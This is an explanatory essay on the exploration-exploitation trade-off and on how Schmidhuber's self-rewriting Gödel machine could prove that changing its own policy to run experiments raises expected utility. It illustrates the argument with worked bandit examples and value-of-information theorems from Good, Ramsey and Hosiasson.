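# Exploration and exploitation in self-modifying agents: when an agent should rewrite its own behaviour to run experiments

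## The trade-off and the self-modifying agent

An agent that does not know which of its options yields the most reward can either choose the one it currently believes is best, which is exploitation, or act to learn more about its environment, which is exploration. Both use up the same limited supply of steps, and the resulting exploration-exploitation trade-off comes up in statistics, economics and machine learning. It takes an unusual form in a self-modifying agent, a program that can rewrite its own code. Such an agent can change how it picks actions so that it runs experiments from then on, but it needs some reason to think the change is a good one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one approach in 2003. His Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises expected utility, the average of the possible rewards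 weighted by their probabilities.

### Why learning costs something

Suppose a woman on a twenty-day contract in a town she hardly knows has to choose where to eat lunch each day. She remembers one café from an earlier visit and would give its lunches 6 points out of 10. She has never been to the other café, across the street. The points are her reward, the quantity she wants to maximise. Her policy is the rule by which she picks a café, such as "always the first one" or "try the second one tomorrow and then stay with the better". Her horizon is the number of future lunches she takes into account, here twenty.

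If she always eats at the first café, she collects 120 points. Suppose she tries the second café on the first day. If its lunches are worth 3, she goes back to the first café and ends with 117, 3 points fewer. If they are worth 9, she stays and ends with 180. If she waits until the last day to try it, a bad lunch still loses her 3 points, but a good one gains her only 3, because she has no later lunches at which to use what she has learnt. The later she tries the second café, the less she can gain from it, while the possible loss stays at 3 points.

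A real kitchen has good and bad days, so one visit may mislead her. She may need several visits, and each may mean a worse lunch. She also cannot learn about the second café while eating at the first. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) makes the same observation about shoppers, who learn the quality only of the products they buy. Education involves the same trade-off on a larger scale. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) points out that a student who stays on for another year delays using what she already knows.

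Researchers study the trade-off in its simplest form as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) describes an agent with N options, or arms. At each step t, from 1 to the horizon T, the agent picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's probability distribution, which stays the same throughout. Each arm i has a mean reward m(i), which the agent does not know. The agent tries to maximize the sum of the means of the arms it picks over all T steps. Equivalently, it tries to minimize its total expected regret, which grows by m* − m(i) each time it picks arm i, where m* is the mean of the best arm.

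In the lunch case, if the second café averages 9, each lunch at the first adds 3 points of regret, and a woman who never explores accumulates 60 points without noticing. If the second café averages 3, trying it once adds 3 points of regret and her other lunches add none. She cannot calculate either figure beforehand because she does not know the gaps between the arms, and *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) notes that estimating them requires trying all the arms.

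*Learning to Play* (2026) uses two slot machines to illustrate how long it can take to find the better option. One pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1, and the other pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. The first pays an average of 1 dollar a pull and the second 2 dollars. But a player who tries each machine a hundred times has about an 82% chance (0.998 to the hundredth power) of never seeing the second one pay. In that case, her records will almost certainly favour the worse machine. The first 1,000-dollar win takes five hundred pulls on average, so a player with only fifty pulls left may reasonably wonder whether it is worth trying to find out which machine is better.

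*HAMLET* (2020), a paper on choosing among learning algorithms, defines exploitation as taking an action with the highest estimated value, and exploration as taking any other action, which improves the agent's estimate of that action's value. The label therefore depends on the agent's current estimates. Either kind of step can both earn a reward and teach the agent something. The woman still eats on the day she tries the second café, and she learns a little more about the first café's kitchen each time she has lunch there. The loss from exploring is the difference between what the step yields and what the action with the highest estimated value would have yielded.

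*Expanding on Repeated Consumer Search Using Multi-Armed Bandits and Secretaries* (2020) traces the problem to Thompson in 1933, while *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* traces it to Robbins in 1952 and adds that Rothschild brought it into economics in 1974, using the example of a firm that does not know the demand for its product. The same survey treats bandits as a special case of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. This special case leaves out how an action can change the agent's later options, which matters a good deal for machines acting in the world. For example, a robot that drives into a valley to explore it may not have the fuel to drive out again.

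### What a self-modifying agent can change

A simple program could choose a café each day by keeping an average score for each one. It goes to the café with the best average, except on every tenth day, when it picks at random. The averages change from day to day, and the favourite may change with them. The formula for the averages and the rule about every tenth day never change, because a programmer wrote both. The programmer could also have written a schedule that makes the random visits rarer over time. The program's behaviour would then become very different from how it began, but it would still be following the programmer's schedule.

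Conventional learners are all of this kind, according to Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. He calls them "hardwired": they improve some limited type of policy through experience, but they are not themselves part of what they can improve. When somebody wants a better learning algorithm, a human being has to invent it and to show that it is better. His terms for the alternative are exact. He gives the name "policy" to everything in a learner that can change, and "learning algorithm" to whatever changes it. If the learning algorithm has changeable components that belong to the policy, the learner has a self-modifying policy, and it can alter the way it alters itself. (This is a wider use of "policy" than the usual one, a rule for choosing actions.)

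A self-modifying version of the lunch program could replace "every tenth day" with "every day this week and then never again". It could record who was cooking instead of keeping averages. It could also rewrite the routine that generates such changes. But being able to rewrite itself does not give the program a way to choose good rewrites, and a bad one may damage the code needed to correct it.

The Gödel machine is Schmidhuber's answer to that difficulty. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own unprovability. The machine has a single life of T time steps, where T may or may not be given in advance, and its software is one program, p. Part of p is the interaction subpolicy e, the code that acts on the environment. At the start, e can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, even a poor one. Another part, the proof searcher, runs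 alongside e and produces pairs, each consisting of a candidate program called switchprog and a proof. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the rewards. The search continues until a proof establishes the target theorem, which states that running the current switchprog now has higher utility than leaving p as it is. The machine then runs switchprog, which may rewrite anything in p, including the proof searcher.

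Utility here is a sum over the rest of the machine's life. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, writes it, with t for the present step, as

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where s is the state of the machine, Env the state of the environment and r the reward at each step. E_μ stands for the expectation under μ, the probability distribution that governs how the environment responds. The machine may not know μ. What it has is a set M of possible distributions, which reflects whatever it does know about its surroundings.

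This formula already allows for exploration. A step that earns little can have high utility if it leads to larger rewards before time T. This is the same calculation as in the lunch example, with the machine's lifetime in place of the contract. Schmidhuber also counts the time spent on computation, including proof search, so a machine working out whether to experiment is using time it could have spent experimenting or earning rewards. The woman choosing a café can ignore the time she spends deciding, but a machine that has to find a formal proof may not be able to.

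### The passage on experiments

Section 6.1 of *Gödel Machines* lists eight kinds of rewrite that might turn out to be provably useful, from changing the proof searcher's share of time to spending ten years of a hundred-year life on building faster hardware. The second concerns only e. Schmidhuber imagines an initial e that regularly stores limited memories of past events. These might allow p to derive that it would be useful to modify e so that e conducts experiments to learn more about its environment and uses the results to get more reward. In this sense, he writes, the machine embodies "a principled way of dealing with the exploration vs exploitation problem". He adds that conducting an experiment may have higher expected utility than not conducting it, even if the result later suggests continuing to act as the previous e would.

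e stores memories because a proof in this design can use anything in the machine's state, including past inputs. If e kept no record, the proof searcher would have only the initial axioms and current inputs to work from. The record provides premises for showing that the machine's knowledge has a gap and that filling it would be worthwhile.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot needs at least one litre of gasoline an hour and has to find hidden depots in partly unknown surroundings. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends when the tank is empty, when it falls off a cliff, or after a hundred years at most. To extend the example, suppose that its present e drives back and forth to one known depot, and that its stored memories show the depot yielding a little less each month. A rewritten version, e', would use some fuel to explore the next valley and then go wherever the supply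 was better. The robot makes the rewrite, finds the valley empty, and returns to its old routine with less fuel. The trip was a loss, but Schmidhuber remarks that the rewrite could still have been right, because the machine had to judge it before anyone knew what was in the valley.

The machine can go back to behaving as it did under the old e without restoring e. In the robot's case, e' contains both the trip and a rule for what to do afterwards, and "go back to the old depot" is one branch of that rule. If the robot takes that branch, its behaviour looks the same as before, but its program has changed permanently. The machine therefore has to prove that the experiment, combined with the way e' will use its result, is useful.

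"Principled" presumably means that the machine applies the same test to an experiment as to any other rewrite, including one that speeds up a subroutine. It has no fixed share of random actions, like the tenth day in the lunch program, and no bonus for novelty. That is attractive, but it doesn't tell us how often an experiment would pass the test. Schmidhuber gives no theorem about exploration and no worked example in the passage, and he claims only that such a derivation is possible ("might allow p to derive").

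Schmidhuber released the first version of the report on 25 September 2003 and two more before the end of that year. The fourth, dated 27 December 2004, contains the full passage. The 2003 versions probably contained it too. An earlier layout of the report, in which the discussion is section 3 instead of section 6, already refers to a supermarket example in its section 3.1. In the later layout, that example is the sixth item in the list that includes the passage, so some form of the list existed before the 2004 revision. The earliest certain date for the remark about expected utility is December 2004. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, an eleven-page conference paper from 2005, omits the whole passage, which is a little odd given the title, though lack of space may well explain it. Schmidhuber restored the passage almost word for word in the 2009 journal article,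 changing "vs" to "versus".

The claim therefore rests on a few sentences that hardly changed in the years after 2004, and they leave three questions open. One is what makes an experiment rational when its result changes nothing. Even if we agree that the robot was unlucky rather than foolish, we still don't know how much fuel the trip was worth or when it would have been foolish to go.

A Gödel machine also needs enough information to prove that an experiment is worth running. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time. This limit seems to be a problem for experiments, since an agent has the most reason to explore where it has the least information, and there it may also have the least to build a proof from.

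Finally, it is unclear how much this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary learners also explore, and a Gödel machine may start with one of them as its initial policy, e. Such a machine would run experiments from the start, before proving anything, and the proof searcher's role would be to change which experiments it ran or to stop them.

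## Why an experiment can be worth running even if it changes nothing

Whether the robot should have driven into the empty valley depends on what it could expect when it set out, and Schmidhuber's gasoline example has no figures for that. A two-armed bandit problem is small enough to work through.

### A trial that will probably fail

Arm A gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. Arm B gives 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. B is either good, with a success probability of 0.9, or poor, with a success probability of 0.2. The agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, is 0.3 for good and 0.7 for poor. It therefore expects B to give 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 per step, well below A's 0.6.

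With twenty steps left, the agent earns 12 if it always chooses A. Suppose it tries B once, keeps B for the other nineteen steps if the trial succeeds, and returns to A if it fails. The trial earns 0.41 on average. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, a success raises the probability that B is good from 0.3 to 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. This raises B's expected reward to about 0.661 a step, slightly more than A's 0.6. A failure lowers the probability to about 0.05 and B's expected reward to about 0.24. Each later step therefore earns an average of 0.41 × 0.661 + 0.59 × 0.6 = 0.625, and the whole plan earns an average of 0.41 + 19 × 0.625 = 12.285.

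This is 0.285 more than A alone would earn, but the agent will probably end up with less. With probability 0.59 the trial fails, and the agent returns to A and finishes with 11.4, having missed the 0.6 that A would have earned on the first step. With probability 0.41 the trial succeeds, and the agent can expect about 13.56, a gain of 1.56. The expected total is still higher with the trial because a failure loses less than half of what a success gains.

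In a self-modifying agent, "always choose A" would be the old e, and the plan with the trial would be e'. In about six cases out of ten, e' would act exactly as e would from the second step onwards.

### Value before and after the result

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, distinguish what information is worth once its content is known from what it is worth beforehand. Let a′ be the act that the decision maker would choose without the experiment, and a(z) the act that is best after the experiment has produced outcome z. The conditional value of the sample information z is the difference between the two acts, with both judged by the revised probabilities:

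v(z) = E[ u(a(z)) | z ] − E[ u(a′) | z ]

If the outcome leaves the choice unchanged, a(z) and a′ are the same act and v(z) is zero. v(z) is never negative, because a(z) is by definition the best act given z. Before the experiment, the decision maker can calculate the expected value of sample information, which is the average of v(z) over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

In the two-arm problem, the act is choosing an arm for the last nineteen steps, and a′ is arm A. After a failure, v(z) is 0. After a success, it is 19 × (0.661 − 0.6), or about 1.16. Success has probability 0.41, so the expected value of sample information is 0.41 × 1.16, or about 0.475. This is the trial's value of information, the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it. The trial's value in hindsight is its actual gain or loss, including the reward from the trial step itself.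 This is a loss of 0.6 after a failure and a gain of about 1.56 after a success.

So the failed trial did have value of information, even though its result changed nothing. But some observations are worthless. If arm A gave a reward of 0.7, a success would still raise B's expected reward only to 0.661, so the agent would return to A whatever it saw. Then v(z) is zero for both outcomes, so their average is also zero, and the trial loses the agent 0.29 of reward on average.

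Two successes in a row would raise B's expected reward to about 0.83, above A's 0.7. An agent that tries B, repeats it only if it succeeds, and stays with it only after a second success can expect about 14.32 from twenty steps, compared with 14 from A alone. A trial that could not change the choice of arm by itself can therefore still be worth running if the agent can use the result to decide whether to run another. An observation is worthless only if no outcome could affect anything the agent does later, including what it observes next.

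### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

Suppose that, before choosing an arm, the agent could watch somebody else pull arm B once and lose nothing by watching. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that accepting such an offer never lowers expected utility. He was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence to one that rests on less. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Ayer was criticising the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, a horse's probability of winning given only its jockey is as correct as its probability given the jockey and a hundred other facts. Good answered that the extra facts lead to better bets on average.

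The proof takes only a few lines. Let H(i) be the possible states of the world, u(i,j) the utility of act j in state i, and E(k) the possible results of the observation. An agent that chooses now gets the expected utility of its best act:

max over j of Σᵢ P(H(i)) u(i,j)

An agent that looks first will choose the best act for whichever result it sees. Beforehand, its expected utility is

Σₖ P(E(k)) × [ max over j of Σᵢ P(H(i) | E(k)) u(i,j) ]

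By Bayes' theorem, P(E(k)) P(H(i) | E(k)) equals P(H(i)) P(E(k) | H(i)). The contribution of result k to the expected utility of act j is therefore Σᵢ P(H(i)) P(E(k) | H(i)) u(i,j), which we can call g(j,k). Looking first is worth Σₖ maxⱼ g(j,k). Choosing now is worth maxⱼ Σₖ g(j,k), because the probabilities of the results add to 1 in every state. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two formulas differ only in the order of adding and maximising.

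With one step left to play, each value of g for the two arms is the probability of a result multiplied by the arm's expected reward after that result.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0.246 | 0.354 | 0.600 |
| Choose B | 0.271 | 0.139 | 0.410 |
| Choose the better arm for each result | 0.271 | 0.354 | 0.625 |

An agent that chooses now has to pick a whole row, and the best row adds up to 0.600. An agent that looks first can pick the larger entry in each column. Each of these entries is at least as large as the best row's entry in the same column, so their sum is at least as large as that row's total. The two sums are equal only if one act is best for every result that might occur, in which case the observation could never change the choice.

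Leonard Savage had already stated the idea informally in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he also proved a version of the theorem. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage's remark that "the person is free to ignore the observation". Someone who has looked can still do whatever they would have done without looking, so looking adds options without removing any.

Frank Ramsey wrote a version of this argument in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published. It uses a graph of the best act's expected utility against the probability that B is good. For a single step, the graph is flat at 0.6 until that probability reaches about 0.57, and then it climbs to 0.9. A graph of this kind can bend upwards but never downwards, so a straight line between two points on it never falls below it. An observation moves the agent's probability from 0.3 to either 0.05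 or 0.66. The expected utility after observing is the height at 0.3 of the line between those two points, which is 0.625, compared with 0.6 without the observation. Skyrms notes that Ramsey also covered indirect evidence, where the experiment reveals only something relevant to the question. The gain is still positive unless the evidence is irrelevant.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson seems to have been the first to publish the result, in a 1931 article in the journal *Mind*. In one of her examples, a photographer who can take pictures only in fine weather is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. She had spent the academic year 1929–30 in Cambridge, where she probably read a different unpublished paper by Ramsey. Good credited Raiffa and Schlaifer and a 1965 textbook by Dennis Lindley, but Hosiasson's part went largely unnoticed until Torsell reconstructed it.

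### What the proof assumes

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and goes on to examine what the proof presupposes. It depends on quite a few conditions:

- The evidence costs nothing to collect or use. Good allowed for a small cost, so long as the agent can ignore it.
- The agent maximises expected utility and has one definite probability for each possibility. Wheeler shows that the result can fail if its beliefs are imprecise.
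- The agent is certain that it will revise its probabilities by Bayes' theorem and then choose the act that is best by the revised probabilities, so that it cannot misuse the evidence.
- Its preferences do not change between looking and choosing, and the answer it learns does not itself alter what an act is worth in a given state.
- Looking leaves the world and the available acts as they were, which rules out striking a match to find out whether it is dry. It also causes no one else to act differently.
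- The agent's choice of an act has no bearing on which state it is in.
- What the agent learns is true, and the possible results do not overlap, so that exactly one of them is true in each state.

Without the condition about overlapping results, a free and true observation can do harm. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines four equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 4, which we can picture in a circle. The agent learns only that the true world is one of three, which are in fact the true world and its two neighbours. It may bet on "odd" or on "even", winning 4 if it is right and losing 6 if it is wrong. Without evidence it declines both bets. In world 2 it learns "1, 2 or 3", puts the probability of an odd number at two thirds, bets on odd and loses 6. In every other world it also makes the wrong bet and loses 6. An agent that knew how the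 evidence worked and could tell exactly what it had learnt would infer that it was in world 2, because "1, 2 or 3" comes up only there. The example depends on the agent failing to make that inference. A program that records its exact input and revises its probabilities on the whole of that record avoids the problem.

The condition about the agent's choice matters in some versions of decision theory. Skyrms illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. An experimenter has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she predicted that the subject would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that he would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist treats his choice as evidence of her prediction, so he takes only the opaque box. If she offers him a free look inside first, he will presumably refuse. He knows that he would then take both boxes whatever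 he saw, and that this would be evidence that the opaque box was empty. Good's theorem holds in Savage's theory, where an act gives the agent no evidence about the state of the world.

Good's proof concerns evidence that an agent could still gather, whereas Ayer had asked about evidence that people already have. Good replied that existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting it is another observation. The memories stored by Schmidhuber's initial e would be such a record, although reading them takes the machine time. Graves (1989) argues that evidence still to come has "an essential temporal facet" and needs its own explicit treatment. This seems right for a self-modifying agent, because its present program evaluates an experiment in advance, but e' will receive the result and act on it.

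### The cost of looking

If evidence were always free, there would be no trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent in a bandit problem usually pays for its evidence with steps. Raiffa and Schlaifer therefore subtract the expected cost of an experiment from the expected value of its information, and call the difference the expected net gain of sampling:

net gain = expected value of sample information − expected cost of sampling

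The loss from a trial may depend on its outcome. If a trial of arm B fails, the agent loses the reward of 0.6 that it could have had from A. If the trial succeeds, the agent gains 0.4, since B gave 1 where A would have given 0.6. The expected loss is 0.59 × 0.6 − 0.41 × 0.4 = 0.19, which is also the difference between 0.6 and 0.41. The net gain is 0.475 − 0.19 = 0.285, as before.

Written in this way, the calculation makes it easy to see why the horizon matters. With n steps left, the information is worth 0.025 for each of the n − 1 steps after the trial, while the cost stays at 0.19:

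net gain = 0.025 × (n − 1) − 0.19

With eight steps left this is −0.015, and with nine it is +0.01. The trial therefore pays only if at least nine steps remain.

That break-even point also depends on what the agent does with the result. An agent that keeps B for good after one success will ignore any later failures. If it keeps B only until B first fails, it can expect about 12.44 from twenty steps, and the trial is worth running when at least five steps remain. The agent makes the same first move in both cases, so that move alone doesn't determine the trial's value.

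Raiffa and Schlaifer assume that the agent can measure the cost of the experiment and the benefit of the later choice in the same unit, and that its utility rises in proportion to that unit. In their example, a clinic director is considering replacing an old drug with a new one. The benefit of a test is the number of extra patients cured afterwards, and its cost is the effect on how many patients in the test are cured. The assumption fits an agent whose utility is the sum of its rewards. It fits the gasoline robot less well, because a long trip could leave it with too little fuel to use what it has found.

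There is a limit on what any experiment can be worth. Suppose someone could tell the agent for certain, before the first of its twenty steps, which kind of arm B was. If B were good, the agent would switch and gain 0.3 points per step, or 6 points in total. If B were poor, it would stay with A and gain nothing. B has a 0.3 chance of being good, so the expected value of perfect information is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points. Real experiments give the agent less than perfect information, so it can reject any series of trials that would lose more than 1.8 points on average, without working out what they might reveal. This limit is usually much easier to compute than the value of the trials themselves.

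### Judging the decision by its outcome

True information can leave an agent worse off in the end, even if the agent uses it correctly. Pettigrew gives an example. Someone thinks that sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy, an average of 7, so she would stay in. Then she learns that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so she goes. In fact it is windy, and she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have got indoors.

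She was still right to check whether it was raining. Checking gains her 6 if it is sunny, loses her 2 if it is windy and makes no difference if it is rainy, an average gain of 4/3. A trial of arm B can mislead an agent in the same way. About a third of successful trials happen when B is a poor arm, and an agent that then keeps B for the remaining nineteen steps will collect about 4.8 points instead of 12. The figure of 12.285 already includes these cases.

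Judging the decision by its outcome relies on information the agent did not have when it decided. The agent would do better if it tried B only when the trial was going to succeed, but it cannot tell in advance which trials will. In a hundred separate problems like this one, an agent that tries B each time can expect about 59 failures, which lose about 35 points in total, and 41 successes, which gain about 64. If the agent counted every failed trial as a bad decision and stopped trying B, it would avoid the losses but miss the larger gains.

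One of Hosiasson's arguments concerns long runs like this. She considered a series of bets in which the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of the events. As Torsell explains, a bettor with more evidence then actually wins at least as much over the whole series as one with less. There is no such guarantee for a single bet, or for a robot with only one life. In those cases, the argument for the experiment rests on expected utility alone, and it will not persuade someone who rejects expected utility as a guide to unrepeated choices.

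A good outcome can mislead us just as easily. Suppose an agent with four steps left tries B, intending to keep it if the trial succeeds. If the trial succeeds, the agent is lucky and can expect about 0.58 more than it would have got from A. But the plan had an expected loss of 0.115, and no way of using the result in the steps left would have made the trial worthwhile.

Schmidhuber's remark about experiments whose outcome favours the previous e concerns the opposite case. It follows from averaging over outcomes before any of them is known, so it holds for any agent that maximises expected utility. A failed experiment can still have been a mistake. If the robot's memories already showed before it left that the valley had been dry for years, the trip was a mistake. An empty valley alone is much weaker evidence against the decision, because an agent that gave its trial a 59% chance of failing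 has little reason to doubt its probabilities after one failure.

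## How a Gödel machine proves that it should experiment

A few lines of arithmetic show that an agent with twenty steps left should try arm B. Before a Gödel machine rewrites itself to do so, it must prove from axioms about its hardware, code and surroundings that the rewrite has higher utility than carrying on unchanged. Schmidhuber describes in detail how the machine derives such proofs but never applies the method to an experiment. The two-arm problem is small enough to work through as an example.

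### State, utility and axioms

The machine's state s(t) is a string of bits containing everything it stores at time step t. The string includes a counter, *time*, which goes up by one at every step, the latest input x, the output y, and the software p, which includes both e and the proof searcher. In the two-arm problem, y would select the arm to pull and x would hold the reward. One pull takes many time steps, and the proof searcher runs in between. A fixed rule F produces each state from the previous state of the machine and of the environment: s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)).

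Utility is again the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. In a 2005 version of the paper, Schmidhuber sums rewards over the lifespan the machine can expect in its present state, so an action that prolongs its life can raise its utility. He also allows other utility functions, and the choice affects exploration. A function that used the worst case instead of the average would rule out trying arm B, because arm A guarantees 12 points over twenty pulls and any plan that includes B might bring in fewer.

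The proofs start from six groups of axioms:

| Axioms | General content | Content in the two-arm problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes s | How the instructions of e and e' run, and how long a pull takes |
| Reward | What inputs are worth, and what computation and actions cost | A gives 0.6; B gives 1 or 0 |
| Environment | How inputs depend on earlier outputs | B always succeeds with probability 0.9 or always with 0.2; the prior for 0.9 is 0.3 |
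| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings | Bayes' theorem and the rules for averages |
| Initial state | The contents of s at step 1 | The code of e and of the proof searcher |
| Utility | The function u | The sum of rewards up to the last pull |

These axioms can be very concrete. In one of Schmidhuber's example reward axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 of s, which only an outside input can change, read "11". The initial-state axioms require p to contain a full description of itself. Schmidhuber says this apparent circularity is no fundamental problem, since a program can include a routine that prints the program.

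A programmer can copy the hardware axioms from a manual, but the environment axioms are assumptions about the world. They can range from only the assumption that a computable probability distribution governs the inputs to a description of surroundings that the machine can predict completely. The utility formula doesn't specify how to average over several possible distributions, so the environment axioms in the table include a prior, which the machine needs to calculate the value of B.

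### From a proof to a rewrite

The proof searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques, each of which builds a proof line by line. One instruction, get-axiom, adds an axiom to the proof. Another, apply-rule, adds whatever follows from two earlier lines by a rule of inference, such as the rule that takes "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". A third turns a readable part of the machine's current memory into a theorem, so that proofs can use what has happened since step 1. Proof techniques can add lines only in these three ways, so every line in the proof is correct if the axioms are.

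A proof technique can also propose a rewrite by using the instruction set-switchprog, which copies part of the technique's working memory into the part of s called switchprog. In the two-arm problem, switchprog would then hold a short program that overwrites e with e'. The technique must then prove that running this program is a good idea, and it calls check() to test whether it has done so.

check() looks at the last line of the proof and acts only if that line is a target theorem:

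u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁) ]

Here t₁ is a time step in the near future, and switchbit is a bit of s that starts at 0. The sign ⊕ means the state is the same except for the change in brackets. The left side is the utility at t₁ if switchbit is 1, in which case switchprog takes over. The right side is the utility if switchbit stays at 0 and p continues as before, with e choosing arms and the proof searcher looking for other rewrites.

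If the line has this form, check() tests whether it can still set switchbit before t₁. If it can, it sets the bit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁, and hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite anything in s except hardware-reserved parts such as the clock and the input. Nothing else in the program can set the bit or start switchprog. If it is too late, check() exits without making the rewrite.

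The target theorem includes the time t₁ because finding and matching a proof takes time, during which the machine's situation changes. This matters for experiments because they lose value as the end approaches. The plan of trying B once and keeping it after a success gains something only if at least nine pulls remain. If the proof search takes so long that only eight pulls remain at t₁, the target theorem is false, although the same theorem was true for an earlier t₁.

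### The two-arm problem as a theorem

As before, e always chooses A, while e' pulls B once, stores the result, and continues with B only if that pull succeeds. Suppose twenty pulls remain at t₁. For simplicity, suppose at first that switchprog also deletes the proof searcher, so nothing can change e' afterwards.

For the left side, the proof uses the hardware and initial-state axioms to show what s will contain after switchprog has run. It follows that e' will select B first and use the stored result to choose the other nineteen pulls. The environment axioms and Bayes' theorem then give the probabilities of the results. Combined with the reward and utility axioms, these give an expected total of 12.285, as before, minus any reward deducted under the reward axioms for making the switch.

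The right side is harder to calculate. The program e earns 12 from twenty pulls, but if the machine continues unchanged, it also continues to search and may find another rewrite. Suppose for now that the machine can prove that no other search could finish before the last pull. The right side is then exactly 12. If the switch itself loses less than 0.285 in reward, the target theorem holds and the machine can prove it.

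A Gödel machine can often prove that a rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the utility of making it or of not making it. Schmidhuber points out that a proof technique only has to determine which of the two is higher. His example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that this change is worth the negligible time it takes, whatever the precise gain.

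The same holds for the trial of arm B. Let q be the prior probability that B is good. The first pull then changes the expected total by 0.7q − 0.4 compared with A, and each of the other nineteen adds 0.35q − 0.08. Together this makes

gain from switching = 7.35q − 1.92

which is positive whenever q is greater than about 0.261. If the axioms state only that B is good with a probability of at least 0.27, the machine cannot calculate the utility of e', but it can still prove that e' is better than e. It needs an estimate that is good enough to settle the comparison, and for many experiments a rough one would do.

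This partly answers an objection by Zhang in *Godel Machines*, a PhD student's commentary on the design. He writes that assuming a searcher able to compute expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He argues that if a Gödel machine could solve the problem of general intelligence, building one must be at least as hard as solving that problem. The searcher needs less than Zhang supposes, because it doesn't have to compute expected utilities exactly. But it still has to prove which is greater, and a person still has to supply axioms that make the proof possible.

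### Storing the result

The proof searcher takes its premises from the memories that Schmidhuber's initial e stores. Storage matters just as much after the rewrite, because an experiment's whole gain comes from later choices that depend on its result.

Suppose e' pulled B but didn't record the result. The next input would replace the result in x, so e' would have to make the same nineteen remaining choices whether B succeeded or failed. Its best option would be to go back to A, for an expected total of 0.41 + 19 × 0.6 = 11.81. That is 0.19 less than it would expect from always pulling A, so the target theorem would be false. Storing one bit, the result of the trial, is enough to make the theorem true. Schmidhuber therefore wants enough time between inputs for a program to copy each input into storage before the next arrives.

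Forgetting can also make a machine prove that the wrong experiments are useful. Suppose e had tried B once, failed, and stored nothing. The machine would still put the probability that B is good at 0.3, and it could prove that a trial was worthwhile. With a record of the failure, the probability would be about 0.05. Even a success on a second trial would then raise B's expected reward only to about 0.34, so the machine would go back to A whatever the result, and the trial would be a waste. If e had instead recorded a success, the machine could prove that it should switch to B without another experiment.

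A forgetful machine's proof is valid given what the machine has stored, and it may reach the same conclusion again after the second failure. An initial e that keeps poor records can therefore lead to too many experiments as well as too few.

### Comparing the experiment with waiting

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that if the machine runs a switchprog after proving a target theorem about it, then running it at that point has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later. The theorem assumes that the utility function can be written in the formal language and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. It answers an objection that Schmidhuber raises himself. A target theorem mentions only one switchprog, which seems to imply that the machine would run the first one it could prove to be an improvement,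 even if a better one could be found later.

The proof compares the machine's two choices at t₁, which are to run the present switchprog or to leave switchbit at 0. If the machine leaves the bit at 0, the searcher continues and may find a better switchprog later. The right side of the target theorem is the utility of this choice, so it already accounts for every later switchprog the searcher would find. If waiting for one of them were better, the machine could not prove that running the present one has higher utility.

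The two-arm problem shows how this can block an experiment. Over twenty pulls, the plan e', which keeps B for good after one success, has an expected total of 12.285. Keeping B only until it first fails raises that to about 12.44. Suppose that the machine has found only e', but its searcher would find the better plan after eight more pulls. If the machine waits, it collects 0.6 from A on each of those eight pulls and uses the better plan for the remaining twelve. Its expected total is 12.296, slightly more than e' would earn, so the target theorem for e' is false. If the better plan would take nine pulls to find, waiting would earn about 12.268, and e' is the better choice.

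Even when the machine cannot predict what its searcher will find, it can sometimes calculate an upper limit on the value of a later discovery. Perfect information about B would be worth 0.09 per remaining pull, since B has a 0.3 chance of being better than A by 0.3. If the machine can prove that no other rewrite could take effect until only three pulls were left, waiting could gain at most 0.27, which is less than the 0.285 gained from e'. The proof then holds whatever the searcher might have found. With four pulls left, the limit rises to 0.36, and the proof would require more information about the search.

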